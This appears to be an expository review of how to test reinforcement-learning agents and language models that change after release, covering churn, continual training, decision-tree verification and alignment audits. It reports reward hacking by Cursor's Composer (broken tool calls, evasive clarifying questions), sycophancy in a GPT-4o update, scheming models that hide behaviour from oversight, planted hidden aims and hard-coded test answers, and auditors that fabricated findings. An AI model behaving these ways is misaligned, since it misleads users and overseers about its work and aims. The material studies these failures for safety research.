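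Schaul and colleagues looked for the cause of churn by removing possible causes one at a time. Churn stayed high when they held the training data fixed, and when they replaced the agent's shifting estimates of future reward with the returns it had actually received. It dropped sharply only when they froze so much of the network that the part still being trained was a linear model. Their best explanation is that churn comes from combining a deep network, in which any update can affect every state, with noisy updates, for example from small batches of data. Small gaps between the values of the best and second-best actions also contribute, since an algorithm that widened those gaps reduced churn.

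Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn more narrowly, as change on inputs that were not in the training batch. That is the change a tester should worry about most, because nothing in the batch called for it. For an update on state $s$ and action $a$, they approximate the resulting change in the value of another pair, $\bar s$ and $\bar a$. Leaving out the step size, it is

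$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a) \approx \nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\;\delta(s,a)$$

Here δ is the error that the update corrects, and the product of the two gradients measures how much the two estimates depend on the same weights. An update that teaches a driving agent about roundabouts will also change its action values at traffic lights if the two situations share weights. Nobody can judge that overlap by looking at the two scenes, but a tester with access to the gradients could calculate it for a given pair.

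These side effects can build on one another. A shift in the value estimates changes which actions the policy favours, the changed policy affects the next value estimates, and both changes bias later updates. Tang and Berseth add a training penalty for changes to the network's outputs on a separate batch of data, and report less churn and better learning across several kinds of agent. Schaul and colleagues found that churn can also help an agent learn by making it try different actions. But most of this benefit remained when the network that chose the actions was refreshed only about once every 1,000 updates, so agents seem to churn far more than they need to.

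The 10% figure is for value-based agents and should not be applied to language models. Because a language model samples its next token, a small shift in the probabilities seldom reverses a choice. The type of training also matters. In a preliminary test, a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits changed its answer for the average image only about ten times over thousands of updates. But an early result from Schaul and colleagues hinted at high churn in some agents that learn a policy directly. Tang and Berseth also found that churn undermines proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that tries to limit how far each update moves the policy. The limit applies to the states in the batch, and churn can move the policy further in other states.

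### From changed choices to changed episodes

Even a little churn can affect many episodes, because each episode contains many choices. If a fraction $w$ of states has a new preferred action and an episode lasts $T$ steps, the chance that the episode includes at least one changed choice is $1-(1-w)^T$, assuming the steps are independent.

| States with a new preferred action | Affected episodes, 50 steps | Affected episodes, 300 steps |
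|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Consecutive moments in a drive resemble each other, so real steps are not independent, and changed choices probably come in clusters. If 50 steps behave like ten independent groups of five, changing 1% of choices affects only about 10% of episodes, though each affected episode then contains several changed choices. In any affected episode, the first changed action can send the agent into states that the old test never visited. Even if the update left its choices there unchanged, nobody has tested them.

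Many changed choices do no harm. In some states the action has no effect, as when the agent tries to move sideways while its character is falling. In others, two routes lead to the same place, so going up and then left is as good as going left and then up. Schaul and colleagues checked this in Catch, a toy game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. The game is small enough that they could calculate the true value of every action. Late in training, most changes occurred while the ball was still high and the paddle had time to spare. Changes became increasingly rare in the critical states, where one wrong move would miss the ball.

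The Atari results are less reassuring. In Pong, only moving up, moving down and staying still matter, so many of the 18 actions available to R2D2 were duplicates. If churn only swapped equivalent actions, most switches would have been between duplicates, but they were not. The scores still held steady, so either these choices mattered little at the time or the agent made up for them later.

Suppose a tester replays the observations from 1,000 recorded CARLA drives, each up to 200 steps long, through a new version of the driving agent. If 1% of the choices differ, there are up to 2,000 changes. One might keep the car slightly further left on an empty road, while another might release the brake one step earlier at a junction. A black-box tester sees both as small differences in a steering or braking command. The tester can let each drive continue to its end, but a safe arrival shows only that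 the change was harmless in that drive and traffic.

Access to the agent's action values would help sort the list. A switch between two actions valued at −63.4 and −63.5 probably matters less than a switch between actions whose values were 5 points apart in the previous version. But these values are the network's estimates, and the update may have made them less accurate.

An unchanged overall score is weak evidence that the agent still behaves as it did before retraining, because the new version may fail in different cases, as the retrained two-legged robot mostly did. Comparing the two versions case by case will at least show whether the failures have changed.

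### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

The Atari agents stopped learning when the researchers ended the run. Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, goes on learning from its customers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Serve the current version to users and collect billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
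2. Convert the users' responses into rewards.
3. Calculate from these rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. Run the new version through several sets of evaluations, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, release it and start again.

The developers train on real use mainly because they can simulate a computer far more easily than the person using it. They keep the cycle short so that the model learns from its own recent behaviour instead of an older version's. For Composer 1.5, they ran an A/B test, which gave some users the new version and others the old one. With the new version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

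The number of runs in the checks before release determines what they can detect. A developer needs roughly 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. After a random test of n runs with no failures, the 3/n bound on the failure rate applies only to the version tested, so each new version must be tested again. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs, or about 14,400 runs a day if a new version appears every five hours. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs per version. If each run is a ten-minute coding task, the developer would have to run 1,000 tasks in parallel for the whole five hours, leaving no time for training.

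A developer can count test runs of older versions towards the current one only by assuming that the updates in between changed nothing important. Suppose each of ten successive versions passes 300 runs without a failure. Together, the 3,000 runs show that the ten versions fail at most 0.1% of the time on average. But the version now in use could have a failure rate of 1% while the other nine never fail.

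Such changes can arise when a model learns to exploit a flaw in how its developer turns interactions into rewards, as Cursor's Composer did twice during training.

Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so let it avoid a negative reward. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.4 points, while a broken call loses none. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

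The second, subtler flaw was that part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward function never stopped favoring questions over risky edits, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. The developers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

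Neither an ordinary test oracle nor a comparison with the previous version is well suited to catching this second fault. A single clarifying question is seldom clearly wrong, so a grader that judges runs one at a time could pass them all. If the editing rate fell by 0.5% of its value with each release, no single comparison would look alarming, but the rate would have halved after 144 releases in 30 days. A developer can guard against slow drift by also comparing each new version with a fixed old one.

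Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training increases the risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores its interactions. But they argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will not tolerate cheating, whereas a simulation just gives the cheating model a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore becomes, in effect, a bug report. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition better.

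Cursor did find both hacks, which supports this reply. But the reply depends on users noticing what is wrong, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough for a user to notice that the agent keeps asking pointless questions, but a security hole in working code may stay hidden for months, and the edit that introduced it counts as a success until someone finds it.

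### An update that users preferred

Users can also reward a fault directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company completed the rollout on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

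OpenAI had checked the model in several ways:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Evaluation designed to measure sycophancy | None in the release process |

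OpenAI had to decide whether to release the model when its test results were good but a few experts were uneasy about it. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision. Early use over the following weekend made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

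Changes to a model's training all act on the same weights, and nobody can find where they interact by reading those weights. OpenAI did test the model with the changes combined, but its tests did not measure the behaviour that had changed.

The A/B test was also weak because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just added the same kind of rating to the training reward. If people give better ratings to a model that agrees with them, training will increase agreement and the A/B test will record an improvement. The test could therefore detect that users were displeased, but not that pleasing them had become the problem. Cursor's A/B test may have the same weakness, since its measures of user satisfaction resemble the responses used to reward Composer.

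OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It has also committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. The new evaluations will catch the next sycophantic model, but not a fault that nobody has thought to measure. In this case, the only warning before release came from people who could not say exactly what was wrong.

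### Testing how well an agent adapts

If an agent will keep learning after release, its developers can test its learning as well as its current policy. Biagiola and Tonella (2022) proposed the first method for this in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*. Plasticity here means an agent's ability to adapt to conditions that differ from those it was originally trained in. Earlier methods recorded whether a trained agent failed in a changed environment, while this one lets the agent continue training there and records whether it recovers.

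The tester first chooses which features of the environment may change. For MountainCar, these might be the strength of the engine and the force of gravity. The method, which the researchers built into a tool called AlphaTest, then works as follows:

1. Pick a combination of values, such as an engine 20% weaker and gravity 10% stronger.
2. Continue training the agent under these conditions and check whether it learns to reach the hilltop again.
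3. Search for pairs of neighbouring combinations where the agent adapts to one and fails to adapt to the other. These pairs mark the adaptation frontier.
4. Estimate the results for the untested combinations in between, and calculate how much of the whole range the agent can adapt to.

The tool draws the result as two maps. The adaptation map is green where the agent adapts, red where it does not, and shaded in between according to the probability that it adapts. The anti-regression map covers only the conditions to which the agent adapted, and shows where adapting made it lose an ability it had before. For instance, an agent that learns to climb with a weak engine might no longer be able to climb with the original one. When more than two features change, the tool groups the points on the frontier and uses decision trees to show which features distinguish the groups.

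The second map is more useful to anyone who wants to keep using old test results. If it is green near the original conditions, small changes in the field should not make the agent lose abilities it already had. Biagiola and Tonella intend the maps to help developers decide whether to allow learning in the field. They studied three learning algorithms on four control tasks.

Between tested points, the maps rely on the usual assumption that similar conditions lead to similar outcomes, but here each outcome depends on a whole further training run, with its own random events. The tester must also be able to describe the coming changes as a few numbers, which is easy for gravity or engine strength but much harder for a change in how users rate a coding agent.

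### Inspecting the training run

Developers usually discard a model's history once they choose a version to release, and outside testers see only that version. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains when testing only the final version might be too late. A scheming model can escape detection at that stage only if two conditions hold. First, it must be competently covert, meaning it avoids visibly bad actions for as long as its developers have effective oversight. Second, its reasoning must be obscure enough that testers cannot predict how it would act in other circumstances. The second condition can hold without any attempt at concealment, because training can make reasoning unreadable by accident.

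Both conditions could arise gradually. A model might at first show a tendency to seek power or to play along with its training, and further training might then remove the tendency or only its signs. Suppose testers find such behaviour in 2%, 11%, 24%, 6% and 1% of runs at five successive checkpoints. If they had tested only the last, they would see a nearly clean model. With all five results, they would know that the rate fell sharply between the third and fourth checkpoints and could ask what the developer did there. Apollo Research is less concerned about a rise and fall in ordinary faults, such as ignoring instructions, which it considers less likely to be a sign of competent scheming.

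It proposes three levels of access:

| Assessment | What the outsider sees | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | Behaviour and raw reasoning of intermediate versions | A tendency that appears and later disappears from view |
| Data inspections | Examples, environments, rewards and recorded episodes from training | Whether training actually rewarded the behaviour, and whether one faulty source or a general pressure caused it |
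| Process reviews | The developer's record of problems and its responses | Whether repeated corrections taught the model to look good |

The last row covers a problem that testing a finished model cannot resolve. A developer who sees alarming reasoning during training may be right to add a set of examples with more pleasant reasoning. But doing this repeatedly selects for models whose reasoning looks harmless, much as rewarding harmless-looking reasoning directly would, and nobody yet knows how much correction is too much. Two models with identical test results could therefore deserve different levels of trust, depending on how many rounds of correction each went through.

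Developers have good reasons to refuse such access, since training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets. As a first step, Apollo Research suggests sharing only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or starting with an old training run. It also points out that outsiders could work during training, whereas tests of the final model delay its release.

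The organisation says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and nobody has yet seen a fully fledged schemer on which to test the idea. It also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the demand for them. The weaker claim, that a series of checkpoints can reveal a trend that the last one alone does not show, is better supported. Researchers found the growth in reward-seeking during o3's training only because they could compare checkpoints.

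A trend across checkpoints does not explain why a behaviour is spreading. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a model's trait more or less common. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training set-ups.

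Two such pressures might look the same in an agent's behavior. Flattery could spread because graders prefer flattering answers, or because it happens to accompany some other quality that they reward. In the first case, the developer would have to change how the graders judge. In the second, a few examples of good answers without flattery might be enough. Debate over which explanation is right has so far been mostly qualitative, and Apollo Research hopes that measurements will give the two sides common ground. Measuring the pressure would also give testers some basis for predicting whether flattery is likely to increase with more training of the same kind, which they can't tell from its rate at one checkpoint.

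### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators have to decide how large a change must be before old test results no longer count. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an approach in which certain events trigger new tests. These include a model surpassing the previous best on general benchmarks, significant updates, further training for a specialised field, a longer context window and new tools such as web search. Several of these leave the weights untouched, but connecting a model to more software can still make it more dangerous. The approach suits occasional large releases. When a new version appears every five hours, each update may be too small to count as significant, even though a month of updates together is significant.

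The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess whether a system meets the law's requirements before they put it on the market. They must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

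Article 43 makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers of these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

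The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A change outside the plan generally needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

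Both systems go further than the US aviation authority, whose first approvals will cover only software that stays fixed in use. They are reasonable, because no agency could review a new version every few hours. But they shift the regulator's attention from the agent to the plan for changing it. The developer of a reinforcement-learning agent cannot promise that any particular rule will survive retraining, so the plan has to specify which tests each new version must pass.

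Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain an insulin-dosing agent every month, as long as its average results on 2,000 simulated patients do not get worse. A new version could meet this condition by doing slightly better for most patients while giving a few others a dangerous dose. A stricter plan would block any version that gives even one simulated patient a dangerous dose. But a version that gives such a dose to one patient in 1,000 would still have about a 14% chance of passing each month.

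## What readable policies and access to internals add to testing

An insulin-dosing agent can treat 2,000 simulated patients safely and still give the next one a dangerous dose. A proof that the agent is safe for every patient in a stated range would rule this out within that range, but it requires a policy that a computer can analyse case by case, which large networks seldom are. Some researchers have therefore copied trained networks into simpler policies that people can read and proof tools can analyse. Others have kept the network and examined more than its actions, by checking the predictions an agent makes while it plans or by giving auditors a language model's activations and training data.

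### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a policy made of yes-or-no questions, and every path through them ends in an action. For MountainCar, the single question of whether the car is moving right can be enough. If it is, the car pushes right, and otherwise it pushes left. This always adds to the car's momentum, and anyone who reads the tree can see why the car backs up the opposite slope.

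Good trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained trees to imitate a network that already performed well. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the network and record each situation together with the action it chose.
2. Draw a training set from these records, favouring situations where a wrong action would be costly.
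3. Train a tree to predict the network's action from the situation.
4. Run the tree, which makes mistakes and so reaches situations the network rarely meets. Record what the network would have done in each one, and add this to the records.
5. Return to step 2, and after a fixed number of rounds keep the best tree.

The weight of a situation $s$ in step 2 is the gap between what the network expects to earn and the value of the worst available action:

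$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

At a junction where "left" is worth 4.1 and "right" is worth 4.0, the weight is 0.1. At the top of a staircase, where a wrong turn would end the delivery and earn nothing, the weight is 4.1, so VIPER samples the staircase 41 times as often as the junction.

The weighting matters because a policy can match the network in nearly every state and still fail. Bastani and colleagues give an example where a policy that differs from the best one only at the turn-off to the reward gets no reward, while another that differs in almost every state gets nearly all of it. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree that achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes, counting both questions and final actions. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to achieve the same score.

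Even the smaller tree is readable only because its questions are about quantities such as the ball's position and speed. The original network played from pixels, and a tree that used the brightness of single pixels would explain very little.

### Proving what the tree will do

Bastani and colleagues also built a simpler version of Pong, in which the player's paddle guards the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. A network and a 31-node tree copied from it both played perfectly in tests. But the researchers tested the network in only 50 games, so its failure rate could still be about 6%.

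To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers used the fact that each path through it leads to one fixed action. For any given path, simple linear formulas therefore predict where the ball and paddle will be next. The researchers combined these formulas with the claim that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen will return there within 40 steps, and had Z3, an automatic solver, search for a starting position that would make the claim false. If Z3 shows that none exists, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many starting positions. The tree can then never lose, because the same argument applies again after each return to the upper half.

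Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers located the region where the tree chose badly and added one question at the top of the tree to correct it. Z3 then proved that no counterexample remained. Each check took less than five seconds. By contrast, developers who retrain a network to remove one failure have to search the new version for other failures.

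A tree also makes it easy to calculate how far an observation can shift before the action changes. For the Pong tree, the calculation took under three seconds per situation. For a network trained for the comparison, a leading network-analysis tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same five situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Performance, size and fidelity

The cost of copying depends on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with trees limited to a size of 1,024:

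| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander, separate thrusters | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The tree loses almost none of the reward on the three simplest tasks, but 44% of it on HalfCheetah. A larger tree can do better. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues copied a weaker HalfCheetah network with a loss of only 4%, but their tree had 9,757 nodes. A proof tool may be able to handle a tree of that size, but a person is unlikely to read it.

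In the first version of LunarLander, the tree landed the spacecraft better than the network it had copied. That is useful if the tree will replace the network, but it also shows that the two behave differently, so the tree is a questionable guide to the network. Researchers measure how closely the two match by fidelity, the share of situations in which both choose the same action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives examples from Atari games in which fidelity did not predict how well a simple model played. In Road Runner, a tree outperformed its network while agreeing with it only 54.7% of the time. In Ms. Pacman, a different kind of simple model agreed with its network 82.9% of the time and played badly.

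Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, built a 199-node decision tree to copy a neural network that switches connections in an electricity grid. The tree first checks which of a substation's busbars a particular element is connected to, and an engineer can judge whether that is a sensible place to start. The tree chose the neural network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. If disagreements were independent, the two would agree on ten choices in a row only about 9% of the time.

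### How far a proof about the tree reaches

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to extend a result from trees to the original networks. Their agents are five simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Trees that used the drones' raw observations reached only 78.2% fidelity. With hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, fidelity rose to 97.9%, with about 1,800 questions per drone.

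The researchers then used a model checker, a program that calculates how probable an event is in a model of the system, to test 18 requirements. The trees met 16 of them, including all five on safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The drones missed a performance target that required a 50% chance of capturing everything within 200 steps; their chance was 43.8%.

For the networks, the only guarantee that follows is

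$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and ε the share of situations in which tree and network disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the right-hand side is about 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound rules out nothing. It treats every disagreement as a possible collision, and an episode contains about four. To guarantee a collision rate below 1%, the trees would have to match the networks in more than 99.996% of situations.

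Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%. The results agree closely, partly because only 7% of the disagreements happened near a possible collision. But the evidence that the networks are safe comes mainly from an ordinary random test. A proof protects users directly only if developers deploy the tree itself and accept any loss of performance.

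Even then, the proof holds only for one fixed policy in a model of its environment. The simplified Pong has no friction, and Bastani and colleagues could not prove anything similar about the Atari version because they had no model of how its ball and paddles move. Farooq and Iqbal assumed that drones start in random places, so their result does not cover drones that start in a cluster. Their model also uses 1,000 recorded runs to estimate how neighbouring drones behave, and they do not claim guaranteed bounds. After retraining, developers need new trees and a new check. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven, so developers could run it before a monthly release but would barely have time between releases five hours apart.

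A tree can also give the wrong reason for a network's behaviour. Suppose developers extract a tree from the driving agent that stops for the cars ahead instead of the red light. In a simulator where red lights and stopped cars always appear together, a tree that checks whether the light is red would have a fidelity of 100%. VIPER queries the network in new situations that the tree reaches, but these come from the same simulator, so they would not reveal the difference. An engineer who read this tree would trust the network too much.

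### Checking an agent's predictions while it plans

Some agents already contain readable steps. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game built on the StarCraft 2 engine. Every 30 seconds, each player buys buildings that produce troops, which march along two lanes to attack the opponent's bases. Before buying, the agent searches two rounds ahead. One learned component selects which purchases to consider, another predicts how the game will look after each combination of purchases, and a third estimates the chance of winning from there. The predictions use terms a player would understand, such as the health of each base.

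The researchers adapted CheckList, a method for testing language software, so that people could write rules that the agent's predictions should never break. For example, a base can't gain health in this game, so a tester can search for predictions in which one does. The agent's developers first applied such rules to a single game that the agent had lost, although it won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents. The agent made only 29 decisions in that game, but it predicted 103,520 changes in the game's state while making them.

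| What the rules of the game forbid | Violations among the agent's predictions |
|---|---|
| The enemy's top base gains health | 26,540 |
| The enemy's bottom base loses health although the agent has no buildings there to produce attackers | 6,311 |
| The agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 |
| A unit called an immortal appears without a building to produce it | 663 |

Of the 663 impossible immortals, 611 appeared in the search before the agent's last decision. The developers suspect that the agent had too little experience with immortals, which it seldom buys. This gives them something specific to try in further training, which they could not have learned from the agent's loss alone.

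Lam and colleagues then invited seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but had never seen the agent. After a half-hour tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 to be correct and 12 to describe something suspicious enough to investigate. The other 16 were based on misunderstandings of the game. About two-thirds of the usable rules were original, and some exposed flaws that the developers had not known about. For example, one student wrote a rule that an agent whose top base has no health left has no chance of winning in that lane, but the agent had predicted otherwise.

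Rules like these make good test oracles because anyone who knows the game can tell that a base should not heal, even though nobody knows the best purchase in most positions. The study does not establish how much the flaws matter. An agent that overrates the enemy's health equally after every purchase may still choose the right purchase. The researchers also had no comparison group that tested the agent without seeing its predictions, and they did not count the separate faults the students found.

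The method also needs an agent that searches through readable states. It would not work on MuZero, a game-playing agent that plans with learned internal states, or on the Sokoban network, whose plans researchers had to decode from its activations. Language-model agents write readable reasoning, but a rule can check only the steps they write down.

### Finding an aim that researchers planted

To measure how much access helps with language models, researchers need a model whose aim they already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained one to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, in an exercise they called an auditing game. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that a single hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe.

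*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which four teams tried to find a model's motive. The three that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it queries, failed. The result favours access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access.

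The game also doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. In earlier rounds, Anthropic found that interpretability tools had helped auditors mainly by leading them to the training data that caused the odd behaviour. An outside auditor who received only the weights could not have looked up that data.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with a language model that had tools for chatting with the target, searching its training data and reading its activations. This auditor found the motive in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early theory. When the developers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Success again depended on interpretability tools and searching the training data.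 The developers had used the same game to improve the auditor, so these figures may overstate its ability.

An auditor can read a model's activations without knowing what they mean. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the target from an open-weight model. Simple black-box methods failed to reveal its aim, but one internal feature was active whenever the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. In the original open-weight model, that feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers could recognise the feature's new role because they already knew the aim, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not.

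### Which tools helped the auditor

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and does not admit to it when asked. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one additional tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

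| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| The auditor's side supplies the start of the target's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
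| Reports of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that were less resistant to questioning and in which researchers had planted the behaviour with documents describing it. On the more resistant targets, they lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points. The hardest targets were resistant models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. On these, the average success rate over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

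Sheshadri and colleagues call the main difficulty a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor reach the right conclusion. One target hard-coded the answers to test cases, so its programs only appeared to work. A white-box tool gave the auditor a strong clue by reporting features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In other runs, the auditor ignored its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue raw text, it never did, which explains why a helper that did this automatically made such a difference.

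Misleading evidence did more harm than missing evidence. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor investigated those instead. But good clues could help the auditor. On one set of models that criticised proposals to regulate AI, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with a tool that lists active features, and 14 with a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15.

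Access to internals may still be useful despite these results. *AuditBench* measures what one auditor could do with particular tools, and *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of recent papers, points out that Claude Haiku 4.5 was quite a weak auditor. A stronger one might have understood the clue about programming competitions. But the scoring was generous, because it did not penalize wrong guesses. With a real model, somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses.

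### Training auditors and limiting false alarms

False alarms can make an audit useless even if it finds many hidden aims. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim and an auditor detects 42% of them. If the auditor also flags 5% of the clean models, only about 4 of its 54 reports will be correct. If it flags 0.5% of the clean models, about 4 of its 9 reports will be correct.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models that had received hidden instructions to misbehave. Under their first two reward schemes, it learned to cheat by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it had not established. They had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, which made up half of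 the training in the best version.

The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its investigations became about as realistic as those of Opus 4.6, which matters because a target may behave differently if it recognises an audit. Rosu and Wang report that the auditor's skill transferred to the harder models in AuditBench, where training rather than instructions had planted the behaviour.

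The best auditor learned to run controlled experiments, changing one aspect of a scenario at a time and comparing the target's answers. The versions that cheated tended to press the target to confess. The controlled experiments are encouraging because a difference between two answers is evidence that others can check. The auditor's own conclusions deserve less trust, because it was also trained with reinforcement learning and its developers know how reliable it is only from tests on planted behaviours.

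An audit that finds nothing is modest evidence of safety. If one model in ten has a hidden aim, and an auditor detects 42% of such aims and raises no false alarms, finding nothing lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to about 6%. At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest group in AuditBench, the chance falls only to about 8%. Both figures hold only if natural aims are as easy to find as planted ones.

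### Planted aims and natural behaviour

There is good reason to doubt that assumption. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a model on a single subject, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this left obvious traces inside all 33 models it examined. An automated investigator could identify what the models had learned by comparing their activations with the original models', even on unrelated text. The paper describes these traces as artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many subjects and goals and should leave weaker, more scattered traces.

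Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected surprising responses from language models and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of a short random-number program as 2 to 9, although the correct range was 2 to 11. The names of the program's two parameters caused this mistake. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 attempts when the names were "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were "a" and "b".

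The team then turned thousands of such experiments into a test for the tools:

1. Show a strong language model the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt.
2. Ask it how likely the edit is to change the behaviour substantially.
3. Let a second copy also consult a tool that reads the target's activations, up to five times.
4. Compare both sets of predictions with what happened when the team made the edit.

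None of the three tools improved the predictions. The team got the same result with two main target models and with predictors from three companies, and an overnight search for better instructions and settings did not change it. All three tools had helped auditors in earlier games with planted behaviours.

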